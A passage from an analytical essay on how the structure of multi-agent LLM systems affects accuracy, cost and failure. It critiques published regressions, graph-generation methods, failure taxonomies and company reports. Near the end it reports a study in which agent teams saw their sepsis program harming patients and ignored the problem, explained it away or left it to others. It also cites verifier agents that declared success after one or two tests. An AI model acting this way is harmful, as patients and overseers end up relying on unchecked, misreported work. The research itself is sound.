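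Only the single agent's success passes both checks at the usual level of 0.05 (p = 0.004 and 0.018). Its effect is positive, which means only that systems in general do well where one agent does well. Kim and colleagues nevertheless cite these p-values as confirmation that teams bring diminishing returns once a single agent is good enough. The effect that would show diminishing returns is in the second row, which passes neither check. The threshold may still be roughly right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

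Their warning that teams are badly suited to tasks with many tools has even weaker support. The coefficient for efficiency times tools is negative, and single agents have the highest efficiency, so adding tools lowers the formula's forecast most for single agents, which is the opposite of the warning. Another term, overhead times tools, does support the warning, but it is not significant even in the ordinary test. On Workbench, which has the most tools (16), decentralized teams slightly beat the single agent.

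### Errors multiplied by 17

The claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times also comes from the experiment. These numbers cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time on the first four benchmarks, and a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times that rate.

Kim and colleagues report two measures under similar names. The task-level measure is the ratio of error rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. On the four-benchmark averages, the ratio is 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized teams. The 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in a run's record to estimate how much extra work results from coordination failures between agents.

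Independent teams score highest on this measure, which is odd because their agents have nothing to coordinate. In the same paper's count of error types, their rate of coordination failures is 0%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams. In the regression, trace-level amplification has no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66). A developer who thinks "17 times" refers to wrong answers would greatly overestimate the benefit of adding an orchestrator. Neither measure involves deliberate faults, so neither supports the claim that hierarchies are robust to them.

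### The right architecture 87% of the time

A formula that ranks architectures correctly can be used to choose one, even if it predicts their success rates inaccurately. Kim and colleagues report that their formula identifies the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on capability alone and 20% for random choice. Their January 2026 announcement on Google's research blog instead gives the figure as "87% of unseen tasks".

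The hidden configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest, so the tasks were not unseen in the ordinary sense. The figure also stayed at 87% when SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were added, even though R² fell from 0.524 to 0.373. The 87% may therefore describe only the original four benchmarks.

The paper's worked examples have the same limitation. It recommends a single agent for a planning task with 4 tools and a single-agent success rate of 0.57, a centralized team for an analysis task with 5 tools and a rate of 0.35, and a decentralized team for a task with 16 tools and a rate of 0.63. These are the success rates for PlanCraft, Finance Agent and Workbench, so the examples repeat results used to fit the formula. The third recommendation also breaks the 45% rule.

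A harder test used three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. All three had a capability index of 75, above the range of 42 to 71 in the original data. The formula gave the same forecast for each.

| Percent correct | Forecast | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 52.1 | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| Independent | 41.3 | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| Centralized | 48.0 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
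| Decentralized | 49.6 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Hybrid | 56.0 | 39 | 44 | 40 |

The formula ranked the hybrid first for every model and was wrong each time. A developer who followed it would have scored 6 to 9 points below the best architecture. A developer who always chose the centralized team would have scored 2 points below the best on average. The formula's second choice was a single agent, which came last for both Gemini models.

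Kim and colleagues emphasize that the forecasts for teams were off by only 6.1 points on average. Using the average of the four team forecasts, 48.7%, for every team would have been off by 6.3 points, so knowing the architecture reduced the error by 0.2 points. The 45% rule did better here than the full formula, because the two models with weak single agents gained about 40% from their best team, while GPT-5.2, which was right at the threshold, gained 7%.

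Three models on one benchmark are a small sample, and extrapolating beyond the fitted range is difficult with any regression. But a developer who wants advice about a new model usually has to extrapolate in this way.

### Graphs made to order

A formula that chooses among five labels can't recommend a graph outside those five. GPTSwarm (2024) optimizes the channels between agents but does not adapt the graph to each question. The later G-Designer generates a graph for each question. MaAS and AMAS also adapt the system's design to the question, and Guided Topology Diffusion builds a graph through a series of small corrections.

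*TopoDIM* (2026) presents a recent method of this kind, which starts from five agents with different roles and works as follows:

1. A small language model turns the question into a list of 384 numbers. The system combines these with numbers that represent each agent's role.
2. A neural network goes through the ten pairs of agents. For each pair it gives a probability to four options: no channel; a plain channel, where the second agent reads the first one's answer; a feedback channel, where the second agent criticizes the answer and the first tries again; and a debate channel, where the second challenges the first for two rounds and then answers.
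3. The system draws one option per pair according to these probabilities. It excludes channels that would create a loop, keeps the ones the network was most confident about, and drops any agent left without a channel.
4. The agents work through the finished graph once, and the system combines their answers.

With four options for each of ten pairs, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible designs before the exclusions. The network learns which ones to prefer by trial and error on 40 or 80 training questions. After each attempt it receives the reward

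$$R = \lambda R_{\text{task}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{div}}$$

where *R*<sub>task</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *R*<sub>div</sub> is the entropy of the channel types, which is 0 if all channels are of one type and about 1.1 if the three types are equally common. If a graph earns more than the recent average, the network becomes more likely to draw similar ones.

The researchers used values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 for *λ*. At 0.8, a correct answer from a graph with one type of channel scores 0.8, and a wrong answer from an evenly mixed graph scores 0.22. At 0.3, the correct answer scores 0.3 and the wrong one 0.77, so the network would learn to mix channel types even if that led to fewer correct answers. Eighty questions with right-or-wrong results also provide little information for choosing among a million designs. The network may mostly learn which roles and channel types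 are useful in general, and less about which design suits a particular question.

*GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs from ready-made groups of agents instead of single agents. A language model first proposes about 16 groups for a field, such as a code-debugging group in which a reviewer, a syntax checker and a logic validator work in sequence. A trained network then adds one group at a time, chooses which earlier groups send their results to the new one, and stops when it selects an end marker. To get training examples, the researchers try many graphs on each question and keep the smallest of those that give the right answer.

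This procedure can treat a graph that succeeded by luck as a good design. If the three smallest graphs each have an independent 50% chance of answering a question correctly, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds and goes into the training data as an example of a good design. The network then learns to build small graphs, which saves tokens whether or not the structure suits the question. Chen, Zheng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.84% over six benchmarks and about 17% fewer tokens.

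They justify their method partly by citing studies in which structure affects performance more than individual agents' ability does. The regression by Kim and colleagues suggests the opposite, because a better measure of the model's ability improved the regression more than all the coordination terms did.

### The margin over a fixed graph

*TopoDIM* lists average scores over six benchmarks of arithmetic, competition mathematics, general knowledge and programming. These are the results with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model:

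| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 58.9 |
| One agent, told to think step by step | 59.5 |
| Debate | 60.0 |
| GPTSwarm | 60.5 |
| AgentDropout | 61.1 |
| G-Designer | 61.4 |
| TopoDIM | 62.2 |

TopoDIM leads debate, the only method in the table with a fixed graph, by 2.2 points. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, the best and worst fixed structures were 3.2 points apart, and in Shen and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o the gap was 3.1 points. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but generating a graph seems to help about as much as switching from a poor fixed graph to a good one might. The table doesn't include a chain, a star or a tree, so we can't tell from it how TopoDIM would compare with the best fixed graph.

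TopoDIM's lead is probably not just luck, since it came first on all six benchmarks. On HumanEval, though, its 2.8-point lead over debate is only four or five problems out of 164. The gain may also come from the feedback and debate channels, which specify how agents should react to a message as well as who receives it. A fixed graph could use these channels too.

The comparisons also omit a plain vote among five separate answers. Voting added 9.6 points in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* and beat debate on average in Choi and colleagues' experiments. Without that baseline, it isn't clear how much of the 3.4-point gain over one agent requires communication, let alone a specially designed graph. The reported 46% reduction in tokens over earlier methods is larger than any of the accuracy gains and fits the earlier finding that channels predict token use better than accuracy.

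### Tasks nobody has tried

A developer with a new kind of task needs a method that works without being fitted to results from that task. The earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting a benchmark left out of the fit entirely. That was higher than the 0.524 for configurations from known benchmarks, although leaving out a whole benchmark should make prediction harder. The enlarged version instead says that success rates on very different tasks are difficult to predict. It claims that the relative merits of architectures carry over, but its evidence is the 87%, which concerns known benchmarks.

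More models would not solve this problem. With six benchmarks, leaving one out leaves only five examples from which to estimate the effects of tool count and task difficulty. Many different formulas fit five points well but predict different results for the sixth.

Generated graphs have a similar limitation. TopoDIM uses 40 or 80 training questions, a number set for each benchmark, and GoAgent's candidate groups come from instructions written for a particular field. A network trained to arrange code reviewers has no suitable groups for a financial question until someone creates them. To test whether such a method transfers, researchers could train it on mathematics and programming, have it design graphs for planning tasks, and compare those graphs with the fixed graph that did best in training.

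Both generators also need training questions with known answers, and a developer who has those can instead test a few systems on them. If a single agent and a team get different results on 40% of tasks, then by the earlier sample-size formula, about 50 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point gap, the size that Kim and colleagues found on finance and planning. Detecting a 2-point difference between two kinds of team would take nearly 8,000 tasks.

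## Failure records of working systems

Every run of a multi-agent system can leave a trace, a record of the messages its agents sent and the tools they used. If a structure label predicts how a system will fail, the traces of failed runs should differ between stars and chains, even outside experiments designed to compare them.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

Several later papers sort failures with a taxonomy called MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts read 150 traces without fixed categories, noted what had gone wrong, and grouped their notes. Some of them then labeled the same traces separately and revised the definitions until they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model then applied the finished categories to 1,642 traces from seven systems.

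| Group | Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
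| | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

The four most common types make up 53% of the failures, and a single agent could commit any of them. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which have the most to do with who talks to whom, make up less than 3%. Some of these failures may be missing from the count, because someone reading a trace notices a repeated step more easily than a fact that no agent mentioned.

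The machine-made labels are also less reliable than the experts' labels. The labeling model found 77% of the failures that experts marked in a test set. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that different language models disagree about the cause of a failure even when they are given the same answer and the same definitions.

The failure categories depend on what the agents share. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems studied for MAST had a shared orchestrator and workspace, and three of MAST's failure types (repeated steps, lost conversation and restarts) do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Those three account for about a fifth of the failures in the table.

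### Differences between systems

The mix of failures varies from system to system. AppWorld, which Cemri and colleagues classify as a star, often stopped before finishing the task. They suggest that agents in a star without a fixed sequence of steps have trouble telling when the task is done. HyperAgent, which they classify as hierarchical, failed mostly by repeating steps and approving wrong results.

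But AppWorld's agents operated simulated apps, such as email and music services, while HyperAgent's repaired software. Builders choose a structure to suit the task, so records of working systems mix the effects of the two. Suppose that stars and chains both skip a check on 10% of research tasks and 40% of programming tasks. If 80% of the stars' runs are research and 80% of the chains' runs are programming, checks will be skipped in 16% of star runs and 34% of chain runs. Chains will seem to skip checks about twice as often, although the structure made no difference. More traces would not help, since they would come from the same uneven mix of tasks.

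MetaGPT and ChatDev are easier to compare because both imitate a software company and Cemri and colleagues ran them on the same programming tasks. MetaGPT had far fewer design failures and failures between agents than ChatDev, but more verification failures. ChatDev's separate testing and review phases may explain the difference in verification failures better than its graph does.

Cemri and colleagues also changed two systems and measured the effect. In ChatDev, they rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it. Separately, they allowed repeated revisions until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved the work. In AG2, a descendant of AutoGen, they compared clearer prompts with a new division of work among three agents.

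| Percent correct | As released | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4, school arithmetic | 84.8 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, school arithmetic | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

The new structure did better than the revised prompts in ChatDev but no better in AG2. The largest gain was on small programs, where the number correct rose from 8 to 13 out of 32. Even there, most of the failures remained after either change.

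Other failures come from the software around the agents. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for running multi-agent methods, examined the errors of AgentVerse with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Formatting errors caused 53% of its failures on expert-knowledge questions and 57% on competition mathematics. Many of these errors occurred because the model could not write its list of recruited agents in the required format. *MASLab* reports similar problems with MAD, the other system that represents hierarchies in Huang and colleagues' study.

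*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more optimistic that a system's likely failure can be predicted from its specification. In its case studies, a sequential pipeline produced a confident forecast because later stages never checked the evidence, and a team whose members criticized each other dropped a correct minority view. Both failures make sense for those structures. But each case rests on about one forecasting question, so the cases show only that such failures can happen. A third case didn't fit any of the MAST types well.

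### Telling a diagnostic tool the graph

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* tests whether information about the graph helps a language model diagnose a failed run. The model's task is to identify which of the 14 MAST failures occurred, not which agent or step was responsible. Most tools that try to identify the agent or step use only the trace, so nobody yet knows how much the graph would help with that task.

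The main data are 851 traces from three systems, which the paper classifies as layered (ChatDev), centralized (Magentic-One) and a shared message pool (MetaGPT). Cemri and colleagues call ChatDev hierarchical and MetaGPT an assembly line, so a developer looking up the typical failures of a "chain" could end up with those of either system. The mix of failures differed between the three systems by far more than chance would explain. Withheld and ignored information was relatively common in the layered system, faulty verification in the centralized one, and drifting from the task in the message pool. Withheld and ignored information is still rare in the full collection.

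To use this pattern, the researchers gave the diagnosing model the structure's label, a short description of how such systems tend to fail, and the rate of each type of failure under that label in 400 earlier traces. They scored the diagnoses by macro-F1, where 1 is a perfect score. Each of the 14 types of failure gets a score that combines the share of the model's diagnoses that are right with the share of real failures it finds, and macro-F1 is the average of those scores.

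| Macro-F1 | Trace only | With information on structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-mini, natural failures | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| GPT-5.4, natural failures | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| GPT-mini, injected failures | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.4, injected failures | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The paper reports the gain for each diagnosing model but not for each type of graph. The weaker model's score on natural failures doubled, which could save money, but the other three gains are 0.04 or less.

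Failure rates can improve a diagnosis without any insight into how agents communicate. If a hint in a trace is twice as likely when a certain failure has occurred as when it has not, the hint raises the probability of that failure to 57% in a system where it occurs in 40% of runs, but only to about 10% where it occurs in 5%. In the main data each system has one structure, so the rates for "layered" are in effect ChatDev's rates, and the label "ChatDev" would have worked equally well. The researchers tested the label and the rates separately but report only the combined gain.

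They also produced 408 traces in which the same code ran all four structures in their classification, which removes this confusion. They used these traces to test whether a model could recognize the structure from the messages, and it was right 76.5% of the time. They say only that the failure patterns were qualitatively consistent, and give no diagnostic scores.

To test whether failure patterns transfer to a new system, the researchers trained a conventional classifier on two of the three systems and tested it on the third. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.490 to 0.226, and its diagnoses concentrated on the two failures that were most frequent in the training systems. Because the third system also had a new structure, this test cannot separate the effect of changing the system from the effect of changing the structure.

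### What two companies report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans an investigation and creates several subagents that search in parallel, so its graph is a star. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests.

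Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, compared with 4 times for a single agent. The system therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, so the comparison was not matched on compute. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

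Anthropic recommended the design for valuable tasks that involve a lot of parallel work, more information than fits in one context, or many complex tools. It advised against using the design for tasks where agents must share the same context or depend heavily on each other, which it said included most programming. This advice roughly agrees with Kim and colleagues' later measurements, in which teams improved performance on financial analysis and reduced it on step-by-step planning.

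Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against multi-agent designs in the same month. In "Don't Build Multi-Agents", summarized in *Cognition / Devin*, co-founder Walden Yan argued that agents should share full traces, not just individual messages, because every action contains unstated decisions and conflicting decisions produce bad results. In his example, one agent builds the background for a clone of the game Flappy Bird while another builds the bird. Neither sees the other's choices, so the background may look like Super Mario and the bird may not fit it. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an interview with Yan, compares the loss of information to a game of telephone.

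By 2026 the two companies' positions had moved closer together. Cognition announced in *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) that a coordinating Devin could assign work to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, and resolve conflicts between their results. A month later, Yan wrote that multi-agent systems now worked in a narrower class of designs, where several agents contribute ideas but "writes stay single-threaded". According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), the working designs include a loop between a coding agent and a reviewer, and a small model that consults a larger one on hard problems.

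Anthropic meanwhile became more cautious. *Building multi-agent systems* describes customers who spent months building elaborate teams of agents, then got equivalent results from a single agent with better prompts. It says a team usually costs 3 to 10 times as much as one agent. It also advises dividing work by the context it requires. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the code's design. In one experiment, a team split into planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

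None of this advice depends much on a system's organizational label. An orchestrator with three workers is a star whether the workers divide the job by feature or by profession, and whether one or all of them may edit the files. The parallel design that Yan criticized in 2025 and the one that Cognition released in 2026 are both stars.

These accounts come from people who have seen far more real use than any benchmark covers, but also from companies that sell the systems. The accounts mostly contain advice without the underlying counts. They may omit designs that a company abandoned early, so they cannot show how often those designs would have worked.

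### Who has to check

Both companies recommend a separate agent to check the work. Anthropic warns, however, that such an agent often declares success after running just one or two tests that pass, so including a verifier does not guarantee that the work is checked thoroughly.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by running a controlled experiment and reading the transcripts. One project manager and eight coders, all copies of the same Claude model, wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The manager gave each coder one part of the program. The coders could not message each other, but all the agents could see a shared workspace.

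The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The program therefore could not meet both goals, and the agents had to decide which mattered more. The safety score is the share of sepsis patients that the program treats.

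A second task used a news recommender. Popular articles were often false, and the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how much higher the single agent's score was than the team's.

| Single agent's lead, points | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
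| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |

The team's graph was the same in all ten cases. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model check whether any agent in each transcript tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Some agents noticed a problem but ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after experiments in which people were slower to help in an emergency when others were present.

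The researchers then tried to repair the team. These are the average gains over the unmodified team:

| Gain in safety score, points | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

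The group chat is the only repair to the team that adds channels between coders. It raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Reviews did not reliably help either, whether each coder had a separate reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. For the safety lead, the manager told one of the eight existing coders to make sure the whole system was safe and let that coder edit any file.

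On sepsis, the evidence for diffusion of responsibility is strong. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9. On news it shrank only from 12.4 to 10.4, and naming a safety lead without a specification made almost no difference, so something else must explain most of that gap. The specification worked differently from the safety lead. It did not make agents test more, and the researchers infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts of the program. Because agents chose whether to test, the analysis cannot prove that testing caused the better scores. All the models also came from one company.

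A third task, writing consulting proposals, directly compared a flat team of 11 agents with a hierarchical team of 12, in which a partner delegated through four managers. A language model rated how ethical each proposal was from 1 to 7. Under instructions that put business first, Opus 4.7's flat team scored 0.81 below a single agent, and its hierarchical team scored 0.95 below. However, many single-agent scores were missing. In the four scenarios with complete data, the flat team scored lower than the hierarchical team, at 0.68 below the single agent compared with 0.51 below.

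A communication graph shows who can tell whom about a problem, but not who has to look for problems or who may fix them. Two teams with identical channels can differ in both respects, as the safety lead demonstrates.

The word "hierarchical" describes authority, but it does not supply the missing information. The sepsis team already had a manager. In one version, the researchers required coders to report any safety concern to the manager, who then had to decide what to do. This did not reliably fix the problem, because the manager could read the files but had no tools for editing them, and a coder who never ran the finished program had no concern to report. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably work either.
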